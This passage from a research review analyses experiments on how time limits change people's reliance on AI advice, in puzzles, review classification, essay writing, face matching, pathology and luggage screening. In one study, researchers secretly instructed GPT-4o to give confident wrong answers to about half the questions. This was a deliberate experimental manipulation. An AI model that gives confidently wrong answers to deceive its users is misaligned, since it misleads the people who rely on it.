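The clearest increase comes from the logic puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues, presented at a conference in March 2024. Participants play doctors who treat aliens. Each puzzle lists an alien's symptoms and a set of rules. One rule allows tranquilizers for an alien with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. If low blood pressure isn't listed, participants may be able to infer it from brain fog using another rule. The best of the five medicines, the one that accounts for the most symptoms, scores 1. Other medicines that the rules allow score 0.5, and the rest score 0.

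The AI was simulated. For each puzzle, the researchers' program recommended the best medicine with 60% probability, the second-best with 20% and a wrong one with 20%, so someone who always followed it would score 0.70 on average. Each recommendation came with a one-line reason.

In the second experiment, 316 people worked a single 20-minute shift and treated as many aliens as they could. Some saw no timers. Others saw one clock counting down the shift and another counting down 60 seconds for each alien. The 60-second clock turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then continued into negative numbers, but late answers still counted. People who had to answer before seeing the advice got another 20 seconds to revise, and this limit wasn't enforced either.

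| Group | Accuracy, no clock | Accuracy, clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock | Overreliance, no clock | Overreliance, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Swaroop and colleagues count accepting a second-best or wrong recommendation as overreliance. When participants saw the advice first, the time limit raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008), but accuracy fell by only three. These figures are compatible because the AI gave poor advice on 40% of puzzles, so the rise means about seven more poor recommendations accepted per 100 puzzles. Half of those would be second-best and still earn half marks, so accuracy would fall by at most 5.4 points,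 even if participants would otherwise have chosen the best medicine every time.

People also worked much faster under time pressure, taking 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76. At those speeds, they could finish about 29 puzzles in a 20-minute shift instead of 16. Multiplying by accuracy gives roughly 22 points per shift with time pressure and 12 without it. Under time pressure, people who gave their own answer first would earn about 17 points, and people without the AI about 14. In an emergency room with a long queue, the extra speed could justify accepting more bad advice, although a wrong prescription there may do far more harm than a missed point.

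The time limit lowered accuracy by 15 points among people without the AI and by three points among people who saw its advice first. The AI therefore raised accuracy by 11 points without a time limit and by 23 points with one. But each group without AI had only about 20 people, so the 12-point difference in benefit has a standard error of about seven points.

The groups without AI also help show whether hurried people accept more bad advice because the AI's answer anchors them more strongly or because they are worse at the task, which the first student experiment could not determine. The program chose its bad recommendations at random, so the puzzles with bad advice were no harder than the rest. People working alone lost 34% of the available marks without a time limit and 49% with one. If acceptance of bad advice rises in proportion to those losses, overreliance should go from 0.41 to 0.41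 × 49 / 34, or 0.59, which matches the observed result. With such small groups, a match this exact is luck, but the results give no reason to think the time limit strengthened anchoring. People who can no longer solve the puzzle in time have less basis for rejecting the AI's answer.

Under time pressure, overreliance rose by eight points when people answered before seeing the advice and by 18 points when they saw the advice first. The difference between these increases has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Among people under time pressure, overreliance was significantly lower when they answered first (p = 0.04), and they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle.

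The fourth group got a random mix of puzzles with no advice, advice first, or their own answer first. Without a time limit, this group accepted more bad advice on advice-first puzzles than people who always got advice first (p = 0.001). Other researchers have also found this and call it a scarcity effect, because people seem to rely on advice more when they get it less often. The effect disappeared with a time limit.

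Some people accepted much more bad advice than others, and their behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted their behaviour in the last ten. Swaroop and colleagues therefore divided participants into a more and a less reliant half. On hard, timed puzzles, the more reliant people in the mixture group scored about 55% with advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The less reliant people scored about the same with either order and were faster with advice first. This exploratory analysis had only about 23 people in each half, but it suggests requiring an answer first only from the more reliant people.

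The reported link between speed and overreliance is less convincing. The correlations are −0.04 with the clock and −0.02 without it, yet both have *p*-values below 0.001. In samples of 138 people, correlations that small would be far from significant, so some of these figures must be wrong or mislabelled.

### Carry-over from earlier time pressure

In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, each person worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without the clocks. Comparing people with themselves usually makes an experiment more sensitive because it removes differences between individuals, but here the effect nearly vanished. With advice first, overreliance was 0.51 without the clocks and 0.56 with them (p = 0.13).

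When advice came first, the two experiments differed mainly in the shifts without clocks. With clocks, the results were almost identical, at 39 and 41 seconds per puzzle and overreliance of 0.56 and 0.59. Without clocks, people took 48 seconds in the first experiment and 76 in the second, and their overreliance was 0.51 and 0.41. The first experiment's shifts without clocks therefore did not fairly represent unhurried work.

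The reason is probably carry-over, meaning that once people had found a fast way of doing the puzzles, they kept using it. Half the participants began with a timed shift, so both of their untimed shifts came after it. The other half had one untimed shift before their first timed one. Only about a quarter of the untimed shifts came from people who had not yet worked under time pressure, and, as described earlier, those people later sped up.

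Practice might also make people faster, and the first experiment can't rule this out because it had no group that worked all four shifts without clocks. But participants in the second experiment practised for 20 minutes without a clock and still averaged 76 seconds. Shorter shifts are a better alternative explanation, because five minutes may feel hurried even without a visible timer. That would explain the gap between the experiments, but not why people who started without clocks changed after seeing them.

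Carry-over matters for confidence-based time because the method gives the same person both long and short windows. It could partly explain why the longer windows in the second student experiment barely helped workers reject low-confidence errors. Researchers can avoid the problem by giving each person only one time limit, as Swaroop and colleagues did in their second experiment. An organisation that uses confidence-based time cannot do this, so any carry-over would be part of the rule's real effect.

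### Time before the advice and time after it

A person who must answer before seeing the AI's advice can be short of time either before that first answer or while weighing the advice. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) limited either the time for studying the problem before the first answer or the time for considering the AI's suggestion before the final one. Participants worked on spatial reasoning problems and estimated the number of objects in a display.

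Giving people less time to look at the problem had different effects in the two tasks. People usually followed the AI more when they had more time to revise their answer and make a final decision. This looks like the reverse of the first student experiment, in which workers with more time rejected more of the AI's wrong answers.

The two results are consistent if people move gradually away from their anchor. The anchor was the AI's answer in the student task and the person's own answer in the experiment by Cao and colleagues, where participants generally kept their answer.

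In a hypothetical example, the same mechanism produces both results. A person estimating the number of dots in a picture would guess 100 without advice, and the AI estimates 140. With unlimited time, the person would settle on 120 whether they started from 100 or 140. Each small adjustment closes a fifth of the remaining distance.

| Order | Starting point | After 2 adjustments | After 10 adjustments |
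|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer first | 100 | 107 | 118 |
| Advice first | 140 | 133 | 122 |

Extra time moves the person's estimate 11 dots closer to the AI's if they answered before seeing the advice, and 11 dots further from it if they saw the advice first. In both cases, the extra time brings them closer to the answer they would give after full consideration.

Gradual adjustment is one possible explanation, but short revision times may also lower deference because people need time to read a suggestion and compare it with the problem. Those who run out of time can keep their first answer without considering the advice, whether or not that answer biases their judgment.

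The effect of a shorter first look is harder to predict because it has two opposing effects. A hurried first answer is more likely to be wrong, which gives the person a good reason to switch. But someone who has seen little of the problem also has less basis for judging the AI's suggestion. The stronger effect may depend on the task, which would fit the mixed results.

The alien puzzles had time limits on both phases at once, 60 seconds for the first answer and 20 for the revision. If time pressure on the first answer raises deference and pressure on the revision lowers it, the eight-point rise in overreliance among people who answered first could be the net effect. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the phases separately.

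### A time limit compared with money at stake

Deadlines also make people anxious about doing badly, and financial stakes can cause the same anxiety without reducing the time available. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The set-up closely followed that of Schemmer and colleagues. Workers gave their own answer before seeing advice from a text classifier that was wrong on half the chosen reviews.

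Pressure in this 2024 version came only from money. Some workers had fixed pay, while others started with a possible bonus and lost part of it for each mistake. When mistakes were expensive, workers more often switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one (p = 0.008). When mistakes cost little, workers gave up right answers for wrong advice more often than those with fixed pay. Among the 85 people analyzed, final accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the bonus at risk, although the paper's subtitle states that pressure improves AI-assisted decisions.

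A revised version from August 2025, with a new title and 302 participants, omits that claim. Each participant judged reviews under three conditions: ordinary, with money to lose, and with a 30-second limit. The explanation also varied between participants. Some saw only the AI's prediction, some saw it with influential words highlighted, and some saw a short justification written by ChatGPT.

| Condition | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
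|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52% | 55% |
| Money at stake | 54% | 55% |
| 30-second limit | 51% | 52% |

The paper gives these same figures for all three explanation groups, but its text reports that accuracy differed significantly between the groups. The figures therefore cannot be right for every group and are best read as a rough guide.

With money at stake, workers spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but they were hardly more accurate. Extra time is little help to people who don't know what to look for, and these workers scored close to the 50% they would get by guessing. Several admitted they had guessed.

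The time limit had a more consistent effect, which was harmful. Haduong and Smith write that it stressed participants into relying more on the AI, which lowered relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and accuracy. Greater reliance on the AI does not follow from these measures, because a fall in relative AI reliance means that people follow good advice less, while a fall in relative self-reliance means that they follow bad advice more.

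Suppose people disagree with the AI 100 times, and the AI is right in 50 of those cases. Without a deadline, they switch to the AI's answer in 20 of the 50 cases where it is right and keep their own answer in 40 of the 50 where it is wrong, so they follow the AI 30 times (20 + 10). Now suppose a deadline lowers both rates by ten percentage points. They switch in 15 of the cases where the AI is right and in 15 where it is wrong, which is again 30. They follow the AI as often as before, but it is right in only 15 of those 30 cases, down from 20.

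People who saw no explanation can fairly be described as relying more heavily on the AI under time pressure. Their relative AI reliance hardly changed, while their relative self-reliance fell, so they accepted more wrong advice and about as much right advice. Both measures fell under the time limit for people who saw highlighted words or ChatGPT's justifications, so it is safer to conclude that they judged the advice less well than that they relied on it more. After correction for multiple tests, the differences between ordinary and timed reviews were significant only in the group that saw ChatGPT's justifications.

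The other evidence for heavier reliance comes from participants' comments. One wrote that in the timed cases they "just went with" the AI's decision. If most people had done so, relative AI reliance would have risen towards 100%. The researchers' statistical model has a single coefficient for "pressure", so it cannot separate the effect of the time limit from that of the money.

Each person worked both with and without the limit, so carry-over like that in the alien puzzles could have made the two conditions harder to compare. Haduong and Smith also say that participants had plenty of time to spare but rushed because they were anxious. If so, a longer deadline might not help much, and hiding the clock might help more.

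### Advice that people have to ask for

People often have to open a chatbot and ask it a question before they get any advice. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this arrangement in three experiments, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The tempting answer is ten cents, and the correct answer is five cents.

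Participants could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and a tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a confident explanation. About half its answers were wrong.

The second experiment varied the time limit. Of its 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds per question with a visible countdown, and the rest had no limit. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer. One question, placed at random, came without the AI.

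| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy without the AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Accuracy with the AI available | 51.9% | 38.9% |

(The second and third rows cover only questions on which people opened the chat.)

The time limit did not make people defer more to the AI, but their accuracy still fell. They consulted the AI slightly less often, and when they did, they followed its right answers less often and its wrong answers about as often as before. Researchers usually expect time pressure to increase deference. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), for instance, started from the hypothesis that less time would increase overreliance among people acting as drone operators.

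The time it takes to ask the AI probably explains part of the result. A person with 30 seconds has to read the question, open the chat, type, read the reply and enter an answer. Someone who reads a right answer but runs out of time before entering it gets no credit. The tempting wrong answers take less time because people often think of them without help. This could be why people followed right advice less often, but not wrong advice. The 13-point drop for right advice also resembles the fall in relative AI reliance in the review task. However, the test for a difference between the two drops was not significant (p = 0.10).

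Shaw and Nave conclude that a correct AI can reduce the effect of time pressure. Their main evidence compares participants by how often they opened the chat. When the AI was right, those who opened it at least twice scored about nine points lower under the time limit (71.3%, down from 80.0%), while those who opened it once or never scored 17.5 points lower. But participants chose how often to open the chat, and the time limit may have influenced that choice, so the two groups are not comparable in the way randomly assigned groups are.

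In comparisons that do not sort people by their behaviour, the AI did little to reduce the accuracy lost to time pressure. The limit lowered accuracy by 14.3 points on the question without the AI and by 13.0 on the questions where it was available. When the researchers pooled all three experiments, they estimated that time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without the AI and when a correct AI was available. The AI raised accuracy by similar amounts with and without the limit. In the alien puzzles, however, where the advice was already on screen, hurried people seemed to gain more from the advice.

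The figures also allow an estimate of how accurate an AI must be before frequent users are better off than people without it. Under the limit, frequent users were right on 71.3% of questions when the AI was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, their accuracy is

71.3% × *p* + 12.1% × (1 − *p*).

This exceeds the 32.6% that people scored without the AI once *p* is above about 35%. With no time limit, the break-even point is about 44%. Time pressure lowers the accuracy at which the AI starts to help because people do so much worse on their own. The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that frequent users would have done as well as everyone else without help. An experiment could check the calculation by varying both the AI's accuracy and the time allowed, as van Rossum (2025) did in a master's thesis with advice that was right 60% or 80%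 of the time.

A third experiment with 450 people used rewards and feedback in place of a deadline. Participants who earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned at once whether they had been right, rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers. The comparison group rejected 20.0%. Money had much less effect on the people sorting hotel reviews, who received no feedback. Feedback may therefore have mattered more than the rewards, but Shaw and Nave always combined the two. The questions also differ from the reviews in that a person who checks the arithmetic can see that ten cents is wrong.

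### Essays written in 10 or 30 minutes

In longer tasks, advice at the start may also reduce what people do with the rest of their time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested this for large language models (LLMs) with 393 people recruited online. Participants played city councillors considering an offer from a company that had contaminated the water supply. The company would deal with the damage if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some relevant and trustworthy and others not, and wrote an essay explaining whether to accept.

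Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot with no time limit, people had taken about 20 minutes on average, so 10 minutes put participants under pressure and 30 was ample. As in the student task, nobody could leave early. Some participants could use a GPT-4o chatbot, which had access to the documents, for the first third of the time, some for the last third, some throughout, and some not at all.

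Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgment of a source's trustworthiness. They lost points for made-up content, repeated arguments and writing errors. A language model marked the essays, and one of the researchers checked its marking for 100 participants. After writing their essays, participants summarised as many of the seven documents as they could remember, for up to one point per document.

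| Chatbot access | Essay score, 10 min | Essay score, 30 min | Recall, 10 min | Recall, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who started alone when the time limit was 10 minutes, but worse ones when it was 30 minutes. Zhi and colleagues call this a temporal reversal, and the interaction between access and time was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

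The overall reversal is better supported than the effect at either time limit. With 10 minutes, early and continuous access were significantly better than late access, but neither was significantly better than no access. Late access was of little value at this limit, since the chatbot appeared with little more than three minutes left, and 38% of the group reported making little or no use of it. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly in essay score. The evidence is stronger when the two groups that started with the chatbot are combined and compared with the two that started alone. Those who started with the chatbot scored about 1.3 points higher at 10 minutes, and those who started alone scored about 1.2 points higher at 30. Each difference is roughly three standard errors, though this comparison treats late access and no access as the same condition.

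Extra time raised scores by three points among people without the chatbot, but by only 0.7 among those who had it at the beginning. People with early access and 30 minutes worked without AI for the last 20, twice as long as the hurried groups had for the whole task. Yet their essays contained, on average, only 0.28 more arguments of their own (ones the chatbot had not given them) than the essays of hurried people with early access. Among people who never had the chatbot, the increase was 2.10.

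This is a problem for the idea that more time frees people from an AI's influence. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the chatbot anchored people to their first thoughts. With 30 minutes, people who had continuous access to it looked at an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for those without it. The theory of sensible stopping offers a similar explanation. Someone who has a decent set of arguments after a few minutes sees less to gain from another look at the sources, so they stop before time runs out, even when the limit is longer.

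The experiment does not measure overreliance, since the essay question had no single right answer and the researchers found no case in testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document. People lost marks because of what they left out. An accurate assistant can therefore narrow what people consider without giving them a wrong answer to reject. The agreement rates used in the shorter tasks would not show this.

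Late access had one advantage over working alone for 30 minutes, a more even split between arguments for accepting and rejecting the offer. Both groups produced about the same number of arguments, but the average gap between the number on each side was 3.4 with late access and 4.4 with none (p < 0.05). Some people in the late group had written only objections before the chatbot became available, then asked it for the pros and cons and added points in favour.

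## Time pressure in face matching, luggage screening and pathology

Border officers compare travellers with their passport photographs, luggage screeners look for weapons in X-ray images, and pathologists judge how much of a tissue sample is tumour. They often work in a hurry, and software can advise them on each case. These tasks are mostly visual, so a short time limit worsens people's own judgments before it affects how they treat the advice. An AI can therefore seem to gain influence under time pressure simply because people make more errors for it to correct.

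### Face matching after a short look

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 adults in the United States, none selected for experience with the task, judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each participant saw 26 pairs for 2 seconds each, 26 for 5 seconds and 26 for 10 seconds. After each pair disappeared, participants answered "same" or "different" and rated their confidence. They then saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer. The system was right on 24 of the 26 pairs at each viewing time, or 92.3%, and the researchers told participants so.

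People usually take 5 or 6 seconds over such a pair when unhurried, so only the 2-second window was clearly short. That window limited only how long participants could view the faces before their first answer. They could then think about the system's advice for as long as they liked, but they had to check it against their memory of the faces.

| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
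| First answers right | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answers right | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Changed their answer | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Own errors corrected when the system was right | about 50% | about 51% | about 47% |
| Own right answers given up when the system was wrong | 44% | 45% | 31% |

(The first and fourth rows are calculated from the published averages.)

The advice raised accuracy by 14.8 percentage points at 2 seconds and by 12.2 at 10 seconds, a significant difference (p = 0.005). People also changed their answers significantly more often at 2 seconds. In every window, nearly all the changes were towards the system's answer.

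People can switch to the system's answer more often without becoming more likely to defer in each disagreement. Suppose someone switches in half of all disagreements. If they disagree with the system on 30 pairs in 100, they switch 15 times. If a shorter look makes their first answers worse and they disagree on 36, they switch 18 times. Hua and colleagues explain the extra switching this way.

The fourth row of the table suggests that worse first answers account for roughly two-thirds of the increase in switching. When the system was right, people's first answers were wrong on about 35% of pairs at 2 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. At 10 seconds, people corrected 47% of these errors, so they switched on 14.6% of pairs. The same correction rate at 2 seconds would have led them to switch on about 16.5% of pairs, but they actually switched on about 17.5%. The rest of the increase arose because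 people accepted corrections about three percentage points more often at 2 seconds than at 10, though the 5-second window doesn't fit a steady trend.

Confidence may explain why this rate changed so little. People switched to the system's answer on about 30% of pairs when their first answer was a guess, and on 7% when they were "definitely" sure. Their confidence was similar in all three windows, even though they were less accurate with a shorter look, so they did not strongly feel that they needed more help.

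### Wrong advice about faces

The last row of the table shows a larger difference, in how people responded to the system errors that human checks are supposed to catch. When the system was wrong, people gave up 44% of their correct first answers at 2 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. However, Hua and colleagues found no significant effect of time on the harm done by wrong advice (p = 0.29).

Part of the reason is that the system made only two errors in each window, since more would have made it less accurate than modern systems. That gives 258 answers per window, and fewer than half of people's first answers to these pairs were right. The difference between 44% and 31% is therefore based on little more than 100 right first answers in each window.

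The test also measures the harm in percentage points, which can hide a change in how people treat advice. In a hypothetical example, accuracy on cases the system gets wrong falls from 40% to 22% in a short window and from 58% to 40% in a long one. The test would show no difference, because both falls are 18 points. But people give up 45% of their right answers in the short window and 31% in the long one.

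With shorter viewing times, overreliance was higher and accuracy fell significantly on the pairs the system got wrong. But the shorter viewing times had already made people's first answers to these pairs worse, so much of their agreement with the wrong advice was coincidence. It is uncertain whether wrong advice also became more persuasive.

The choice of face pairs made the AI's errors hard to catch. The researchers used a real face-recognition network that got every pair right, and reversed its answers on the pairs where it had come closest to making a mistake. People's own first answers on these pairs, averaged over the windows, were right about 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The photographs therefore helped people catch the errors much less than the students' records did on the probe trials.

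In every time window, people with advice were still 12 to 15 points less accurate than the system alone. They corrected only about half of their own errors when the system pointed them out, and that share changed little when they had a short look.

Hua and colleagues had already run an experiment with the same aim, also preregistered, using a different set of faces. The results were in the predicted direction, but none of the effects was significant despite a large sample. The researchers suspect that the task was too easy, since participants did unexpectedly well without help. That would fit the account above, because people whose first answers stay accurate under a short time limit make few extra errors for the system to correct. But the researchers chose the harder faces after seeing the first result, so the positive finding needs to be replicated with the same materials, preferably with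 more system errors.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

The 28 pathology experts in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues were much closer to the real users of such systems. Twenty-five were pathologists, and more than half of the group had over 15 years of experience. Half of the 20 images had a 10-second countdown, which changed the screen as it ran down and restricted what the experts could do when it reached zero.

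The AI was a working model that detected cells in an image and calculated the percentage that were tumour cells. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because many came from different collections than its training images. When the experts repeated the task after two weeks, they saw the AI's estimate together with the image, before making their own estimate that day. The 10 seconds therefore had to cover both the tissue and the AI's output.

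The researchers measured reliance with a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1. With *I* for the first estimate, *A* for the AI's and *F* for the final one, it is

|*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|).

Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). A statistical model that predicted the final estimate from the AI's estimate and the expert's first estimate gave a similar result. With the countdown, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

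The measure behind these figures uses the size of each change and ignores its direction, so the figures may not show that hurried experts lean more on AI. An expert who first says 40%, sees the AI's 60% and then says 30% has moved away from the advice. This measure still gives a positive value, 0.25, while the ordinary weight of advice is −0.5.

As a result, the measure can rise just because people's estimates become less consistent. For example, an expert might ignore the AI completely but give a second estimate of an image that is always 5 points above or below the first. If the first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 60%, the measure averages 0.21. If time pressure doubles the difference to 10 points, the average rises to 0.38, even though the expert still ignores the AI.

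Hurried estimates probably did scatter more. Without AI, the experts' estimates were 13.6 points from the correct value on average when they had no countdown and 15.3 points when they had one. The statistical model has a related weakness because each expert had the countdown on the same images in both rounds. A hurried first estimate predicts the expert's estimate two weeks later less well, so its weight falls and the AI's weight can rise. A comparison group that repeated the task without AI would show how much of the increase from 0.48 to 0.54 comes from scatter. The real effect of the countdown on deference could be smaller than 0.06, or close to zero.

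Differences between experts were at least as large as the measured effect of the countdown, which was 0.06. Reliance fell by that amount with each step up a four-step scale of experience, from less than 5 years to more than 15.

### How often the AI spoiled a correct estimate

Some DNA tests require a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it was on the same side of this threshold as the true value. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without help ended up on the wrong side along with the AI. Nineteen of these estimates were made with the countdown and 19 without it.

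The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared with overreliance rates in other experiments. For instance, if the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, the same 38 cases would be 27% of the answers given after wrong advice.

The equal counts are also weaker evidence than they seem that the countdown had no effect. Even if all the estimates were independent, the results would be compatible with the countdown raising or lowering the rate by about four percentage points, more than half of the rate itself.

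When wrong advice did overturn a correct estimate, the final answer was further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 points on average) than without it (19.4). Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as time pressure making the bias more severe. They give only descriptive figures because there are so few of these cases. The difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of about 6, so chance could easily have produced it.

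The AI's overall benefit depends on which result matters to the patient. It reduced the average error to 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. The countdown reduced the experts' accuracy less when they had the AI's help, though this difference was not significant (p = 0.46). But agreeing with the AI moved more estimates to the wrong side of the 25% threshold, which decides whether a test is suitable, than to the right side (38 versus 29).

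The experts gave the AI's estimate much more weight when it was more accurate than their own (0.74) than when it was less accurate (0.30). This might mean they could recognise good advice, but it could also result from how the researchers sorted the cases. An expert who ignored the AI and looked at the tissue again would tend to give a second estimate near the truth, and therefore near whichever of the two earlier estimates was better.

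### Luggage screening with an aid that made many errors

Neither of these experiments shows much change in how people treat a given piece of advice, and a luggage-screening experiment found no sign of any change. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. After a glimpse of the whole image, participants had to move a small window over it with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each bag they looked at. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other 10.

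For half the bags, participants had a simulated aid that was right 85% of the time. A green or red circle appeared before the image, and the advice stayed on screen during the search. In each block of 60 bags, the aid gave eight false alarms and missed one threat.

Participants judged 90.4% of bags correctly when they had 10 seconds and 83.7% when they had 5 seconds. Averaged over both groups, they did slightly worse with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). The aid's effect on accuracy, speed or searching did not differ significantly between the groups, whereas it should have differed if hurried people had depended more on the aid.

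They did use the aid. When a bag contained no threat, they stopped searching sooner with the aid than without it, whether they had 5 seconds or 10.

Rieger and colleagues' suggestion that people were right not to depend on an aid less accurate than they were makes sense for the 10-second group but not for the 5-second group. The researchers report sensitivity, which measures how well someone separates dangerous bags from safe ones, regardless of their general readiness to report a threat. The aid alone scored 2.59, while participants scored 2.81 with 10 seconds and 1.96 with 5, so the 5-second group would have done better by deferring more. They may not have known that, because the researchers had told them that the aid could make mistakes, and their only feedback in the main task was a percentage score after each block.

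The design may also have hidden some deference. The experiment measured dependence through its effects on performance and searching, not by counting how often people agreed with the aid. If time ran out, the computer recorded "no threat", so someone who believed a correct alarm but answered too late counted as having missed the weapon. This would have happened more often under the 5-second limit, making hurried participants look more independent than they were. Each group also had fewer than 25 people, so only a large difference in dependence would have been detectable.

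### Earlier experiments with better aids

Earlier results showed the opposite. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid more than people who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. This extra dependence improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

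Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describe a related 2009 experiment in which time pressure improved performance. Given enough time, people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under pressure, they followed it and matched or beat its performance. In their own experiment, Tunstall and Rice varied how hard the target was to find, and time pressure helped less when the target was easy. This is to be expected, because people who can quickly find the target themselves gain less from following the aid.

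Rieger and colleagues give two reasons why their results conflict with earlier findings. The earlier experiments used much stronger time pressure, which may have left people no option but to follow the aid. The aids in those experiments were also better relative to unaided performance. Both reasons are plausible, and a single experiment could test them by crossing several time windows with several levels of aid accuracy.

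The face-matching results help to decide between the two reasons. The system was far more accurate than the participants, and they knew how accurate it was. Yet they accepted its corrections only slightly more often after a 2-second look, the shortest in the experiment, than after a 10-second one. A good aid and a short look are therefore not enough to produce a large rise in deference. But participants could take as long as they wanted over the final answer, so the strong effects in the earlier work may require time pressure on the decision itself.

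People can also keep habits they formed under time pressure after the pressure ends. In Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010), *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, 72 students looked for targets in two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. They had time pressure in both sessions, in neither, in only the first, or in only the second. Those who began under pressure found that following the aid worked well, and they kept following it in the second session even when they had more time to overrule it.

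The students carried over their deference to the aid, much as people in the alien puzzles carried over their working speed. This did no harm because the aid was right 95% of the time in both sessions. Under confidence-based response time, a habit of deferring learned in the short windows would carry over to the predictions that are most often wrong.

### A conflict between later citations

Rosbach and colleagues cite "Rieger and Manzey (2022)" as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short, while Hua and colleagues cite it as evidence that they rely more. The main cause of this disagreement is that Rieger and Manzey, both psychologists, wrote two papers that can be dated 2022. One, on luggage screening, appeared online in 2020 and in a journal issue in 2022. The other, on a simulated medical search, appeared online in 2022 and in an issue in 2024.

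The luggage paper reports two experiments in which people had 4.5 or 9 seconds per X-ray. When the aid's advice came before people inspected the bag, time pressure lowered performance by a similar amount with and without the aid. When the advice came after they had inspected it, time pressure hurt only the people working without an aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, which contradicts the advantage found in the drone research. The paper's abstract does not report lower reliance, and the similar loss with and without the aid suggests, if anything, that reliance stayed about the same.

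In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search for letters hidden in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made people worse at this when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less of the image under time pressure, and also when they had the aid. People with the aid always did worse than the aid would have done alone.

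Hua and colleagues treat the reduced searching as a sign of greater reliance, but people with less time will search less whether or not they have an aid. Better evidence is that performance with the aid held up while performance without it fell. If people's own searching got worse but their final answers did not, those answers must have depended more on the aid. As in face matching, this can happen without any change in how readily people accept a given piece of advice.

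Neither paper therefore shows that time pressure reduces reliance. The medical experiments are compatible with greater reliance when the aid is highly reliable, and the luggage experiments suggest that the effect on performance depends on when the advice arrives.

### Countdowns and real queues

None of this evidence comes from a deployed system. Only Rosbach and colleagues tested professionals, and they too used an online experiment. They point out that time pressure in a pathology laboratory comes from the number of samples waiting, not from a time limit on each one. Border control is similar. Hua and colleagues cite target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger, far longer than any window in their experiment, but officers must do more in that time than compare two faces.

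A limit on a whole shift also works differently from a limit on each case. A pathologist with 60 slides to read before the end of the day can pass quickly over the clear ones and keep time for the doubtful ones. If they use the AI's confidence to decide which slides are clear, they may come close to the allocation that Rastogi and colleagues wanted an organiser to impose. But they may also spend too long on the early slides and accept the AI's advice on the last ten without question. Hua and colleagues propose testing a limit on the whole task, and cite earlier research in which such a limit did more harm than a strict one on each trial.

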